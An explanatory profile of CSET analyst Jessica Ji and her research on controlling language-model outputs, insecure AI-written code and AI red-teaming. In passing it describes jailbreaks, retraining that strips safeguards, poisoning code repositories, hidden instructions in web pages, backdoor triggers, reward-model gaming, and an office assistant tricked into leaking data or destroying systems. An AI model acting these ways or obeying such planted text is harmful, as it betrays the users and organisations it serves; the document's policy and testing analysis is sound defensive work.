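# Jessica Ji's Career and Research on AI and Cybersecurity Policy

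## Education, career and main co-authors

Jessica Ji is a senior research analyst at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research organisation at Georgetown University in Washington, D.C. She works on CSET's CyberAI Project, a team that studies how artificial intelligence and cybersecurity affect each other. Since 2022 she has written, mostly with colleagues, about how companies try to control what their AI systems produce, the security of AI-written code, AI red-teaming (testing an AI system by trying to make it fail) and who should manage the risks. Journalists also consult her. In July 2026, for example, MIT Technology Review consulted her for the article behind CSET's *Meet GPT-Red* (2026), about an OpenAI system that looks for weaknesses in language models.

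### From software engineering to policy research

According to her CSET staff page, Ji studied computer science as an undergraduate at Princeton University and has a Georgetown master's degree in security studies, and she worked as a software engineer at Expedia Group, the online travel company, before joining CSET. The Expedia job was in San Francisco and the master's degree was from Georgetown's Walsh School of Foreign Service, which CSET is part of, according to the Aspen Security Forum's biography, *Jessica Ji*.

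Neither page has dates. The best-fitting order is Princeton, Expedia, Georgetown and then CSET, though the last two may have overlapped. It is also unclear when Ji joined CSET and whether she was promoted from a more junior title. The earliest dated record of her work there is from November 2022, and CSET's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) lists her as a senior research analyst.

The two biographies also give no reason for Ji's move from software to security. She had a chance to explain it in summer 2026, when the host of the Nexus Podcast episode *Jessica Ji on Frontier AI Models and Cybersecurity* asked about her background and remarked that few people take a direct path into cybersecurity. She said her path might differ a little from his other guests', then described CSET, its audience and her team.

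The 2022 item is a comment that Ji and Ali Crawford, now also a senior research analyst at CSET, wrote to the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates American cybersecurity policy from the White House. The office was preparing a national strategy on the cyber workforce, training and education, and had asked the public for ideas in early October (Office of the National Cyber Director, 2022). It stopped taking comments on 3 November, according to Federal News Network's *Better data, training, hiring processes are key to cyber workforce strategy* (2022).

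Crawford and Ji made five main recommendations in CSET's *Comment to the Office of the National Cyber Director*. They wanted the government to support cybersecurity competitions for school and university students, but warned that there were too few trained teachers and mentors. They asked for the strategy to include professional certifications, which show employers what an applicant can do, but which take time and money to earn and can be hard for job seekers to choose between. They called for more public data on the cyber workforce, modelled on CyberSeek, a website that combines figures on current workers, job openings and the credentials employers request. They urged annual federal funding for outreach and teacher training by colleges that the National Security Agency accredits in cybersecurity. They also proposed expanding CyberCorps, a National Science Foundation programme that gives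 students scholarships in return for government service, and publishing figures on how many recipients complete that service and stay on afterwards.

None of the five concerns AI. The advice on competitions draws on two earlier CSET papers that Crawford wrote with other colleagues. Workforce research was already established in the CyberAI Project. According to CSET's announcement of a further grant, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation had given the project $250,000 for work on the cybersecurity and AI talent pipeline and on AI for cyber defence. Ji's publications on AI models began to appear in autumn 2023.

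### What CSET does and who pays for it

CSET is part of Georgetown University but is funded mainly by gifts. In January 2019, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy committed $55 million over five years to start it. (Open Philanthropy has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving, according to an editor's note on Muehlhauser's *Supporting a New Technology Security Policy Think Tank* (2019).) Its reasons for the grant, given in Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* (2019), are relevant to the kind of work Ji does. The funder expected demands for government action on AI to become more frequent, and thought the results would depend on whether officials had sound technical advice. It also worried that national-security officials cared too much about technological superiority, which does not in itself prevent accidents.

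Open Philanthropy also worried that a new centre might draw regulators to AI too early. Much of its case for funding the centre depended on the first director, Jason Matheny, a former head of the US intelligence community's research agency, and it said it would need to reconsider its support if he left. Under his successor, Dewey Murdick, Open Philanthropy added $42 million, which brought the total to more than $100 million for 2019 to 2025, according to CSET.

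CSET's *Funding Policy* lists Open Philanthropy as the only donor above $10 million. Among technology companies and their charitable arms, Google.org gave between $1 million and $10 million, Microsoft and Scale AI each gave between $15,000 and $200,000, and the chip maker Nvidia gave less than $15,000. For 2025 alone, the policy lists Google.org and Craig Falls as the only two donors above $1 million and does not list Open Philanthropy.

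Ji writes and comments on some of these companies, so CSET's safeguards matter. Under CSET's policy, questions from policymakers and proposals from its own staff determine the research agenda. Employees must disclose outside interests to their managers, and CSET keeps a register of them. Recusal from a project is one possible remedy. This is CSET's own account, and an outsider cannot easily check how the policy works in practice.

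CSET's main audience is the executive and legislative branches of the US federal government. Ji told the Nexus Podcast that it also talks regularly to companies, foreign governments and non-governmental organisations, and increasingly to American states. She said that a few years ago much of the work was basic education about how AI might affect cybersecurity, but by 2026 the officials she met already had some knowledge of the subject.

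### The CyberAI Project: from classifiers to language models

CSET (2019) announced the CyberAI Project on 21 November 2019, with $2 million from the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation. Ben Buchanan, a Georgetown scholar of cybersecurity and statecraft, led the project. In CSET's *Hewlett Foundation Grant to Support Cutting-Edge Research*, he proposed studying the speed of cyber operations, their offensive power, the potential for defence and the risk of accidents. He was also interested in attacks on AI systems themselves. According to CSET, Hewlett later added $3 million, bringing the total to $5 million over five years.

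At that time, AI in cybersecurity largely meant classifiers, programs that learn from examples to sort new items into categories, such as harmless and malicious network traffic. A CSET report from June 2021 gives a fair picture of what researchers then expected. It divided cyber defence into four stages, reviewed the academic literature on each, and predicted incremental gains, above all in detecting attacks and deciding which to deal with first. According to the report, machine learning could also automate a range of other tasks, including some kinds of vulnerability discovery (finding weaknesses in software or AI systems that an attacker can exploit), but many of the most transformative possibilities still needed significant breakthroughs.

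The breakthroughs came with language models, AI systems that developers train on large amounts of text and that produce text or computer code in reply to a prompt. Ji said on the podcast that she did not think anyone could have predicted how quickly these developments would matter for cybersecurity. She said that models now excel at finding vulnerabilities and that AI systems can carry out more steps of an attack on their own than they could six months or a year earlier. She deferred to researchers who specialise in offence on exactly how fast a model can produce a working attack.

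The team's research topics changed accordingly. In 2025 it published on open-weight models, whose developers release the trained parameters so that anyone with enough computing power can run and modify them. CSET reported that the team's analysis also helped policymakers interpret two events that year: the release of R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and the first reported hacking campaign orchestrated by AI, in which Chinese hackers used tools from the American company Anthropic. By April 2026 the project was also studying the financing, computing chips and algorithms on which future AI depends, according to USCC's *Andrew Lohn* (2026), a biography for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission. CSET's *CyberAI* still includes the older topics of disinformation campaigns and competition between states in the project's scope.

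AI safety and AI security are easily confused terms that recur in Ji's work. AI safety, as she uses the term, means reducing harm from the misuse or malfunction of an AI system, such as a chatbot giving a user workable instructions for an attack. AI security means defending the system itself against malicious actors, such as an intruder who steals the model or tampers with its training data. The two overlap because someone who tampers with a model can make it behave dangerously. Two of Ji's co-authors, John Bansemer and Andrew Lohn, argued in a blog post that public debate had concentrated on safety and reliability and lost sight of security, according to the summary on CSET's *John Bansemer* page.

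Within safety, Ji also distinguishes misuse, in which a person deliberately uses an AI system to do harm, from misalignment, in which the model causes harm by pursuing its task in a way nobody asked for. She told the Nexus Podcast that analysts generally understand what human attackers want, which is usually money, data or intelligence. She said she was very uncertain whether the same way of thinking applies to AI agents, which act with some independence.

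### Co-authors

Bansemer is a former director of the CyberAI Project. He retired from the US Air Force as a lieutenant general, having held a senior post in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and, according to the National Cryptologic Foundation, another at the National Security Agency. CSET now lists him among its alumni, after a period as a non-resident senior fellow, so the foundation's biography is out of date in describing him as the project's current director. He and Ji worked together on *Skating to Where the Puck Is Going*, an October 2023 report on how policymakers can anticipate risks from frontier models, and on a later report about AI in critical infrastructure.

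Lohn, a senior fellow, now leads the project. He trained as an electrical engineer and came to CSET from the RAND Corporation, a research organisation where he led work on cybersecurity and AI. In 2023 and 2024 he was director for emerging technology on the National Security Council staff at the White House, under a personnel agreement with CSET, according to CSET's *Andrew Lohn*. His publications include mathematical models of cyber attack and defence and studies of how attackers can fool image-recognition systems. He, Ji and Josh Goldstein wrote the 2023 primer on how developers try to control the output of language models.

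Goldstein brought a different background to that primer, with a doctorate in international relations from Oxford. He is a research fellow on the project and studies online manipulation, especially covert influence campaigns by foreign governments. In one study described on CSET's *Josh A. Goldstein* page, propaganda written by the language model GPT-3 persuaded readers nearly as much as real propaganda from Iran or Russia. Developers' controls are supposed to prevent this kind of misuse.

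Helen Toner, a co-author of the October 2023 report on frontier models, runs CSET. She helped found it after working at Open Philanthropy, its main funder, and holds the same Georgetown master's degree as Ji. She succeeded Murdick on an interim basis on 2 September 2025, according to CSET's *Helen Toner Named Interim Executive Director* (2025). By July 2026, CSET's *Our Team* no longer listed her as interim.

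Ji's more frequent co-authors since 2024 include Colin Shea-Blymyer and Kyle Crichton, both research fellows. Shea-Blymyer has a doctorate in computer science and AI from Oregon State University. Before joining CSET, he helped set up a National Institute of Standards and Technology programme on adversarial machine learning, the study of how attackers deceive AI systems, according to Georgetown University's *Colin Shea-Blymyer*. He and Ji co-wrote the 2024 blog post *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming*, listed on CSET's *Colin Shea-Blymyer*.

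In *Harmonizing AI Guidance*, Crichton, Reddy and colleagues (2025) reduced more than 7,000 recommendations from 52 reports of voluntary standards and best practices to a single framework. They meant it for organisations that want to adopt AI but lack the time, money or expertise to sort through so much advice. Ji was one of seven authors, along with Crawford, Shea-Blymyer and Bansemer. A companion guide on putting such advice into practice followed in April 2026.

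Mina Narayanan and Vikram Venkatram work outside the CyberAI Project. Narayanan is a senior research analyst who specialises in AI standards and testing, and Venkatram is a research analyst who specialises in biotechnology. With Ji, they have written for newspapers and magazines on the division of power over AI. In The Hill in 2025, the three opposed a Senate proposal to ban state-level AI regulation for ten years, arguing that it would stifle American innovation and could endanger national security. Their later article in The National Interest analysed a Trump administration executive order on AI. Articles like the one in The Hill come close to breaking CSET's rule against advocating for policies, though the rule allows its researchers to assess which actions would promote security.

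## Reports on controlling language models and on AI-written code

*Controlling Large Language Model Outputs* (Ji, Goldstein and Lohn, 2023), published two months after the October 2023 report on frontier models, addresses the narrower question of how developers control the text that a language model produces. In November 2024, Ji and three other colleagues published a study of insecure computer code written by language models, which can do damage without anyone intending it.

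### The 2023 primer on model outputs

A language model works by repeatedly choosing a likely next token, meaning a word or part of a word, given the text so far. Nothing in that process checks whether the result is true or harmful, so developers have to add controls. Ji, Goldstein and Lohn described three kinds of output that developers have reason to control. Models produce false information, and people who rely on it for health or political decisions can come to harm. Models also produce biased or toxic text, which can hurt people even when it isn't false. And some users deliberately seek help with hacking, scams, disinformation or, in the worst case, a bomb or bioweapon. Ji and her coauthors were cautious about the weapons scenario and wanted research on how much a model adds to what a person can already find on Google.

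Developers can intervene first in the training data, by removing harmful text. During pre-training, a model learns statistical patterns from text, and it is very unlikely to use a word that never appeared in its training data. Filtering is difficult because the datasets often run to hundreds of terabytes, more than even the developers can inspect, and nobody can easily predict how a given deletion will affect the finished model. In one study the authors cite, filtering made a model less likely to produce harmful text but also lowered its scores on standard tests. Filters can also remove dialects, or text by and about minority groups. The authors thought filtering more promising for small, specialised models than for large ones.

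In supervised fine-tuning, developers train a pre-trained model further on a smaller, labelled dataset that shows the behaviour they want. This adjusts the model's parameters towards a subject or style. For example, training on many instructions paired with good responses enables a chatbot to follow requests in ordinary language. Fine-tuning can also offset a bias from pre-training, such as a tendency to depict all doctors as men. However, it depends on good data, which is unavailable for some subjects and behaviours.

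Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) replaces the labelled examples with people's preferences. Human annotators rank a model's answers, and developers use the rankings to train a second system, the reward model, which scores text by how much people would probably like it. The language model then learns by trial and error to give answers that score higher. RLHF helped turn GPT-3.5 into ChatGPT, but the human labour is slow and expensive. The score also only approximates what people want, so if the process is poorly designed, a model can learn to score well without giving answers that people prefer.

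Constitutional AI, a related method from Anthropic, needs far fewer human labels. Developers write a list of principles, and another model uses them to evaluate and revise the outputs. The result still depends on the choice of principles and on how well the second model applies them. According to the report, RLHF remained the industry standard in 2023.

Controls on prompts and outputs leave the model unchanged. A developer can screen a user's prompt and show a refusal, or have another model rewrite the prompt before the main model receives it. A separate classifier can block toxic output before the user sees it, and human moderators and user reports can catch some of what gets through. Determined users defeat such screening with jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's restrictions, so Ji and her co-authors rated it a basic defence for users who mean no harm. Developers look for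 jailbreaks by red-teaming their own models. Training the filters also burdens the people who must read and label harmful material.

Developers combine all these methods, but some undesirable text still gets through. The primer called the methods "more like sledgehammers than scalpels" because a model that refuses to produce violent content may also be unable to describe the plot of an R-rated film. Open models weaken the controls further, since anyone who downloads one can retrain it, and some research suggests that retraining can undo safeguards even when the user doesn't intend it to. Outsiders could not tell how well each technique worked on the leading models because the companies published so little about it. Lohn had a closer view than most, since Meta and OpenAI paid him to red-team their models while the primer was being prepared, as it discloses.

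The primer describes practice in late 2023, and Anthropic's products show some of what has changed since. In *Claude's new constitution* (January 2026), the company replaced its list of standalone principles with explanations of why its Claude models should act in certain ways, though it kept firm rules for some high-stakes cases. Its filtering has also become more graduated. When Claude Fable 5 launched in June 2026, its safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model. None of the techniques in the primer varied with the user, but in November Anthropic released a single underlying model in two forms. Claude Fable 5.2 is generally available and has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Claude Mythos 5.2.

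### The 2024 study of AI-written code

Ji wrote the second report, *Cybersecurity Risks of AI-Generated Code* (2024), with different co-authors. Jenny Jun is a scholar of international affairs at the Georgia Institute of Technology, and Maggie Wu and Rebecca Gelles were data specialists at CSET. The report divides the risks into three categories.

The most direct risk is that models write insecure code. In 2021, Pearce and colleagues generated 1,689 programs with the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, and about 40% had serious weaknesses. Models also recommend software packages that do not exist, and an attacker can publish a malicious package under the invented name. People may not check the code, since 76% of the 537 technology workers and managers in an industry survey said AI code was more secure than human code. The evidence on whether assistants make their users' code less secure is mixed.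 Perry and colleagues found that students with an AI assistant wrote less secure code, while other researchers found no significant difference.

Attackers can also target the model. They might plant files in public code repositories so that a model trained on them learns to suggest a malicious package, or hide instructions in a web page that the model consults. A model with broad access to a company's internal systems gives attackers another way into those systems.

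The remaining risks are downstream. When insecure AI-written code enters public repositories and developers train new models on it, those models may write worse code. Companies may also accumulate more code than they can maintain and cut the staff who review and patch it.

Ji and colleagues then tested the most direct risk, insecure code. They gave the early 2024 versions of five models the same 67 requests for code in the programming language C. C suits such a test because its programmers manage memory by hand and easily make mistakes. The requests came from LLMSecEval, a set of 150 prompts that other researchers had written to elicit weaknesses on the research organisation MITRE's list of the 25 most dangerous kinds. One is for a function that copies data into a 256-byte block of memory, with the added remark that there is "plenty of room", which encourages the model to leave out a length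 check.

The team ran each answer through ESBMC, a formal verifier. Instead of running a program on some inputs, as ordinary testing does, a formal verifier analyses it mathematically and searches for any case in which it would break a rule, such as reading outside an array, dividing by zero or failing to release memory. ESBMC gave one of four results: the code passed, it failed, it would not compile or could not be checked (an error), or the verifier could not decide, for example because it ran out of time. When the result was an error, the team asked the model for a new answer and checked again.

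| Model | Parameters | Specialised for code | Snippets | Errors at first | Errors after second try |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | about 1 trillion (estimate) | No | 67 | 7 | 6 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 175 billion | No | 67 | 10 | 9 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 7 billion | No | 67 | 22 | 12 |
| WizardCoder 7B | 7 billion | Yes | 67 | 6 | 6 |
| Code Llama 7B Instruct | 7 billion | Yes | 62 | 15 | 13 |

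The sample had 330 snippets, 67 from each of four models and 62 from Code Llama, which never produced usable code for five of the prompts. ESBMC found a bug in about 48% of the snippets (roughly 158) and passed about 30% (roughly 99). The other 22% or so gave errors or no verdict, but many of these were not necessarily bad code. Mistral tended to write a single function when ESBMC needed a whole program, and some of its functions may have been correct. Of the snippets that either passed or failed, about 62% failed.

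The bugs were often serious. The most common were dereference failures (following a pointer to memory the program cannot validly use), buffer overflows (writing past the end of a block of memory) and memory leaks (failing to release memory after use). All five models produced all three types. An attacker may be able to exploit a dereference failure or a buffer overflow to crash a program or take control of it.

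GPT-3.5 had the most passes, ahead of the newer and more powerful GPT-4. Only 12 of Code Llama's 62 snippets (19%) passed. The order of the two OpenAI models deserves little weight, since each model produced one snippet per prompt and a second run might have reversed it. According to the report's text, GPT-4 produced more code that did not compile than GPT-3.5 did, but the appendix lists six such snippets for GPT-4 and nine for GPT-3.5.

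### Is 48% an upper bound?

Ji and colleagues called their result a "rough upper bound" on the insecure code that models produce with minimal intervention. They expected everyday figures to be lower because of the study's limits. The prompts were meant to provoke bugs and did not represent ordinary requests. The three open models were the smallest versions available, because the team ran them on its own virtual machines, and a software company would probably use larger ones. The code also went to the verifier without the review and testing that a well-run company would do first.

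The point about prompts is persuasive. Fu and colleagues examined 452 Copilot snippets in public projects and found weaknesses in 32.8% of the Python snippets and 24.5% of the JavaScript ones, though the two languages have different typical bugs. The point about size is less certain. The two largest models passed most often, but the report also cites Bhatt and colleagues at Meta, who found in 2023 that models with better coding skills were more likely to write insecure code.

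The 48% figure could also be too low. If every unresolved snippet had a bug, it would be 70%. ESBMC also checks only for certain errors, so a program that manages memory perfectly can pass and still show one customer another customer's records. Automated tools rarely catch mistakes of this sort, known as logic bugs, according to Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026). Siddiq and Santos, whom Ji and colleagues cite, checked 130 samples by hand in 2022 and found vulnerabilities in 68% of those from one model and 73% of those from another. The 48% is better read as a high estimate for memory and arithmetic bugs in C, under prompts meant to cause them, than as an upper limit on insecure AI-written code in general.

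### Who should make the code secure

In 2024, users were mainly responsible for checking AI-written code. Ji and colleagues thought they should not be, because many users will not sacrifice speed for security, and small firms and individuals may lack the means to check. This arrangement also conflicted with the White House's 2023 cybersecurity strategy, which aimed to move responsibility from individuals and small businesses to the organisations best able to reduce risk.

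Ji and her co-authors wanted AI developers to remove known vulnerable code from training data, test their models for security as well as function, and keep monitoring them for insecure output. They said companies that build coding tools on top of the models should add automatic checks and suggest fixes. Organisations that produce software should review all code under their existing security practices, whether a person or a model wrote it. They wanted federal agencies to lead the discussion on extending secure-by-design principles to these models. They also asked the people who run public rankings of coding models to include security, since developers otherwise have a reason to neglect it in favour of code that works.

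These proposals are modest. The authors saw insecure code as an old problem that existing risk frameworks could cover, and they did not propose making developers legally liable for vulnerable code their models write. They also called for better security tests, and researchers have since built several.

### Measurements since the report

The newer tests check whether a program works and whether an attack on it succeeds. BaxBench runs real attacks against AI-written web applications. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a systematic review, reports that they succeed on around half of the programs that work correctly. The similarity to 48% is largely coincidental, since the languages, bugs and methods all differ. But BaxBench does address one objection to the 2024 experiment, because it tests complete, working programs and shows that attackers can use their flaws. The review reports similar results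 for coding agents, which explore a project, edit its files and run its tests with little supervision. On the SusVibes benchmark, most of the agents' working solutions were insecure, even when the request included hints about the vulnerability.

Recent models do better in favourable conditions. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, tested five models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, on real C and C++ projects. They found 20 places where programmers had once fixed a memory bug, removed the code and asked an agent to rewrite it from a description. In one version of each task, similar code elsewhere in the project was safe, while in the other it had the same kind of flaw. The researchers then tested the new code with an input known to trigger the original bug.

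GPT-5.6 Sol wrote code that compiled and withstood the attack in 91% of attempts when the surrounding code was safe and 42% when it was flawed. All five agents did worse with flawed surrounding code, by 25 to 49 percentage points, or 35 on average. A warning not to copy bugs narrowed the gap but did not close it. The effect was much smaller, about 8 points on average, when Sun and colleagues asked for new web applications that did not depend on the code next to them.

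The 91% is not comparable with the 30% pass rate of 2024, because Sun and colleagues checked for one known bug per task and ESBMC looked for many. More importantly, Ji and colleagues had feared that bad code would spread through the training of future models, and Sun and colleagues showed that it can spread faster, when an agent reads a flaw in a project and repeats it the same day. The agents recognised the vulnerability in about 70% of cases when asked to review their own flawed code, which supports Ji and colleagues' advice to build checks into coding tools.

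Figures for code already in use are lower. Schreiber and Tippe examined 7,703 GitHub files whose developers had credited an AI tool. They found at least one detectable weakness in 12.1% of the files, with the highest rates in Python, according to *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026). The survey misses unlabelled AI-written code and any weakness a scanner can't recognise. Its result is consistent with the view that ordinary AI-written code has fewer bugs than code from prompts designed to produce them.

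In *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code*, Kahn and Hastings (2026) asked ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Google Gemini for routine automation scripts that an office worker without programming skills might request. Ji and colleagues worried most about such users, who have no review process and may not know that they need one. Every script had exploitable vulnerabilities, and 14 of the 17 types of flaw appeared in code from at least two of the three systems. An AI tool, Claude Code, reviewed the scripts, so the results depend on how accurately it identified flaws, whereas BaxBench used working attacks.

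### Cheaper formal verification

Ji and colleagues doubted that software companies would run all their code through a tool like ESBMC, because of the time and computing power it takes. AI has begun to make formal verification more practical. Anthropic and its partner Theorem reported in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, a kind of proof that used to take experts years.

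The work started from fuzz tests, which feed a program unusual inputs to try to make it crash. Claude turned existing tests into precise statements and then proved that no input of up to 64 megabytes would cause a failure, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian-language news report. The proofs came to about 180 million lines. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files.

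The project used existing libraries, so it provides evidence about a remedy but does not measure how secure AI-written code is. Its guarantees cover only 239 test entry points, on a mathematical model of one type of processor and of Linux, and rule out only crashes, memory errors and failed internal checks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). Code proved this way can still contain logic bugs, as can code that passes ESBMC.

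Proving more requires someone to state exactly what a program should do. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that this has become the bottleneck now that AI can do much of the proving. They write for Runtime Verification, a formal verification company, so they have an interest in the point, but it is sound because a proof against the wrong specification is no protection. Specifying a program is easier where a written standard already exists. OpenNET reported that Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a widely used compression method, conforms to its published specification.

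## Work on AI red-teaming and the reporting of flaws

Since 2023, Ji has written about how weak the evidence from red-teaming language models is and how testers could improve it. Red-teaming gives much weaker evidence than formal verification, which can prove that a program has no errors of a particular kind. This work consists mainly of three CSET blog posts, from 2023, 2024 and 2025, and an interview study from 2026. Shea-Blymyer co-wrote the 2024 post and the interview study. CSET lists all three posts among Ji's publications but does not show whether she had co-authors on the other two. She has also moderated a CSET discussion on the future of red-teaming, with Shea-Blymyer on the panel. The event page calls her a research analyst, which suggests that her senior title came later.

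### A term borrowed from the military

The US military coined "red team" for the people who play the enemy in war games, as Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues recount in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (2024). Cybersecurity firms adopted the term for specialists who attack a computer network as a real intruder would. In August 2023 the White House co-hosted a red-teaming contest for language models at the DEF CON hacker convention in Las Vegas. About 2,200 people looked for flaws in eight leading models, Fortune (2023) reported. Their tasks included getting a model to confidently give a wrong answer to a maths problem or to reveal a made-up credit card number.

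*What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean?*, Ji's post for CSET after the contest, questioned the term "red-teaming". The participants attacked the models by typing prompts, which is more like stress-testing software than breaking into a network. Prompting cannot test the many AI systems that do not take written instructions. It also focuses on safety and neglects security, because a prompting contest does not show whether a company could stop an intruder from, say, extracting data that a model can access through a plug-in.

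Some companies already tested more broadly. Google's published approach included attempts to copy a model and to plant hidden triggers that change its behaviour. Nvidia examined the whole development process and rehearsed failures in tabletop exercises. But smaller companies may lack the money and security staff for such work, so two models that have both undergone "red-teaming" may have had very different tests. Ji described red-teaming as one phase of a longer testing process. She warned regulators that, without an agreed definition, companies could interpret a red-teaming requirement almost as they liked.

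President Biden's executive order of October 2023 mentioned red-teaming eight times and defined it as a structured effort to find flaws in an AI system. But as Feffer, Sinha and colleagues pointed out in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), the order did not specify which risks testers should look for, who besides the developers should take part or how they should report their findings. President Trump later rescinded it.

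### The 2024 contest

Unlike the first, DEF CON's second contest, in 2024, used a single model and aimed to practise reporting flaws. There is no standard definition of a flaw in a language model, so for the contest the organisers defined it as behaviour that significantly violated the model card, which describes how a model and its safeguards should behave. Participants tested the model with Inspect, open-source software from the UK's AI Safety Institute.

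A model chooses its words partly at random, so the same prompt may produce nine harmless answers and then a harmful one. Participants therefore had to show that their prompts were statistically likely to produce bad output, according to CSET (2024), and a team of judges assessed every report by hand throughout the weekend. Shea-Blymyer won the contest, so he and Ji wrote about its rules with some inside knowledge.

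They thought the extra rigour was a step in the right direction. The model card also gives judges something definite to compare an answer with. However, it has the same drawback as a specification in formal verification, because few answers can violate a card in which the developer promises little.

In the vast majority of Ji and Shea-Blymyer's conversations at DEF CON, people used "AI red-teaming" to mean attacking a language model with prompts. They treated an attack on the model's files or the surrounding software as a separate kind of test. The narrow meaning that Ji had criticised a year earlier had become the usual one, at least at the convention. Ji and Shea-Blymyer argued that the two kinds of test need different skills and equipment, and that a company cannot substitute one for the other, but they did not try to reverse the change in usage.

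Researchers also disagree about whether red-teaming has to involve an adversary. Most participants at a CSET workshop in December 2024 thought it did, but some red-teamers say the term now covers safety tests in which nobody plays an attacker. A CSET review of 23 red-teaming resources and related tools shows why the definition matters. An attacker might trick an AI office assistant into emailing out confidential information, or the assistant might destroy part of the company's computer systems while an ordinary employee is using it. A tool designed to test for attacks may miss the second kind of failure. The broader definition seems better suited to AI agents, which can do damage that nobody intended.

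### Why a clean result does not prove safety

The workshop brought together people from universities, government and companies, and led to the third post, from CSET (2025). The post groups the difficulties of red-teaming under measurement, scope, transparency and incentives.

A company that promises to red-team a model for safety is promising to look for failures, but people often mistake this for an assurance that the model will be safe. Red-teaming can prove that a weakness exists with one reproducible failure, but it cannot prove that there are no weaknesses, because testers can try only a tiny share of the prompts that users might type.

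Even the right prompt may not reveal a rare failure. If a prompt produces a harmful answer with probability *p* each time, the chance of *n* harmless answers in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a failure that occurs once in 100 answers, 100 tries will all give harmless answers about 37% of the time. If users later send the same prompt 100,000 times, they will get about 1,000 harmful answers.

Data & Society's *Recommendations for Using Red Teaming for AI Accountability* (2023) warned against using red-teaming as a seal of approval. In a harsher 2024 critique, Feffer and colleagues wrote that presenting red-teaming as a cure for every possible risk verges on "security theater", which does more to calm regulators than to solve the problem. They accepted, however, that companies may use it effectively in private. In her posts, Ji agrees with them about the limits of red-teaming but is more hopeful about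 improving it.

Results also depend on decisions people make before testing starts, such as which harms to look for and whom to put on the team. Gillespie and colleagues at Microsoft Research compare AI companies with early social media platforms, which first relied on their own engineers to judge harmful content and often underestimated the harm to women and minorities. Employees who red-team their own company's products may be unable to refuse the work or raise concerns in public. The material can be distressing to read, and companies send some of the work to outside contractors, whose workers are harder to protect.

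Gillespie and colleagues did not study red teams directly for their essay, but other research supports their argument. In the exercises that Feffer and colleagues examined in 2024, crowdworkers with limited time often returned to the harms that were easiest to provoke and left harder ones untested. For *Organization Matters* (2025), Ren, Cheon and Li interviewed 17 people in China who did red-teaming or closely related work. They found that some harms to vulnerable users went unnoticed until after release, and that organisational resistance and inertia made the testing less effective.

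In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of one such decision, the wording of the testers' instructions. They reviewed 228 exercises and methods, produced 45 variants of real instructions and had an AI attacker follow each one against five models. Changing the type of harm named in the instructions typically shifted the odds of a harmful answer by a factor of about 1.24, compared with about 1.31 for changing the model. A low failure rate may therefore reflect the instructions nearly as much as the model. However, the attackers were all AI systems, and people might respond to instructions differently.

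CSET proposed testing a model both with and without its safeguards to make results more informative. For example, a model with safeguards might give dangerous instructions in 2 of 100 attempts. If it gives them in 80 of 100 without safeguards, the safeguards are blocking most of the dangerous responses. If it gives them in only 3, the model may lack the knowledge, and testers have learned little about the safeguards.

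CSET also suggested using edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one piece of text into another. "Cat" and "cart", for example, are one letter apart. Researchers could use it to compare the prompts that get past the safeguards of successive versions of a model, and to sort those prompts into types. Edit distance is easy to calculate but harder to interpret, because prompts with almost no words in common can be used to request the same thing, and a one-word change may take an expert a long time to find.

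CSET also wanted testers to be clearer about what they are measuring, since people often confuse red-teaming with capability elicitation, which tests what a model can do. One of Ji's 2025 publications is an explainer on the main types of AI safety evaluation and the strengths and limitations of each.

### Testing more than the model

Most red-teaming exercises examine one model on its own, which is poorly suited to assessing the harms that worry policymakers. For example, how much a language model helps a hacker depends on the hacker's skill, how the hacker uses the model, and the network under attack. Red-teaming the model can help assess the first two but not the network. Similarly, an app that combines a language model with a search engine and a weather service can fail because of how they interact. CSET therefore recommended testing whole systems, although this is harder.

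A red-teaming exercise also tests a model at only one moment, so developers need to repeat it as they change their models and safeguards. CSET suggested supplementing red-teaming with limited releases to small groups of users, as software companies do with beta versions, because ordinary users behave in ways that a red team may not think of. It also suggested that a developer could restrict a model to a short list of permitted actions, rather than follow the usual approach of specifying everything it must not do, and have the red team test whether the model keeps to that list. This would suit a customer-service bot better than a general chatbot, whose appeal is that people can ask it almost anything.

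### What a report should contain

Companies publish little about their red-teaming, partly to protect trade secrets and partly because the details could help attackers. In a 2024 study, Feffer and colleagues looked at six well-known exercises and found public examples of the harmful behaviour for only three. Workshop participants from every background wanted more openness, and CSET suggested that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) collect and publish good testing practices.

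For *Improving AI Red-Teaming by Systematizing Red-Teaming Reports*, a 2026 DEF CON poster, Ji and Shea-Blymyer interviewed 17 practitioners about what red-teamers should disclose. They found that the strongest influences on an exercise were the organisation in which it took place and the threat model, a statement of who might attack or misuse a system, why and how. The practitioners agreed that a report should include the threat model, details of the method, the harms found in testing and information that helps someone fix them.

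In the case of the office assistant that leaks confidential information, a statement that it "leaked data in testing" gives a customer little useful information. A fuller report would explain that the testers posed as outsiders who could email the company. It would also include the version they tested, the number of attempts, what information leaked and how often, and which permission the company should withdraw.

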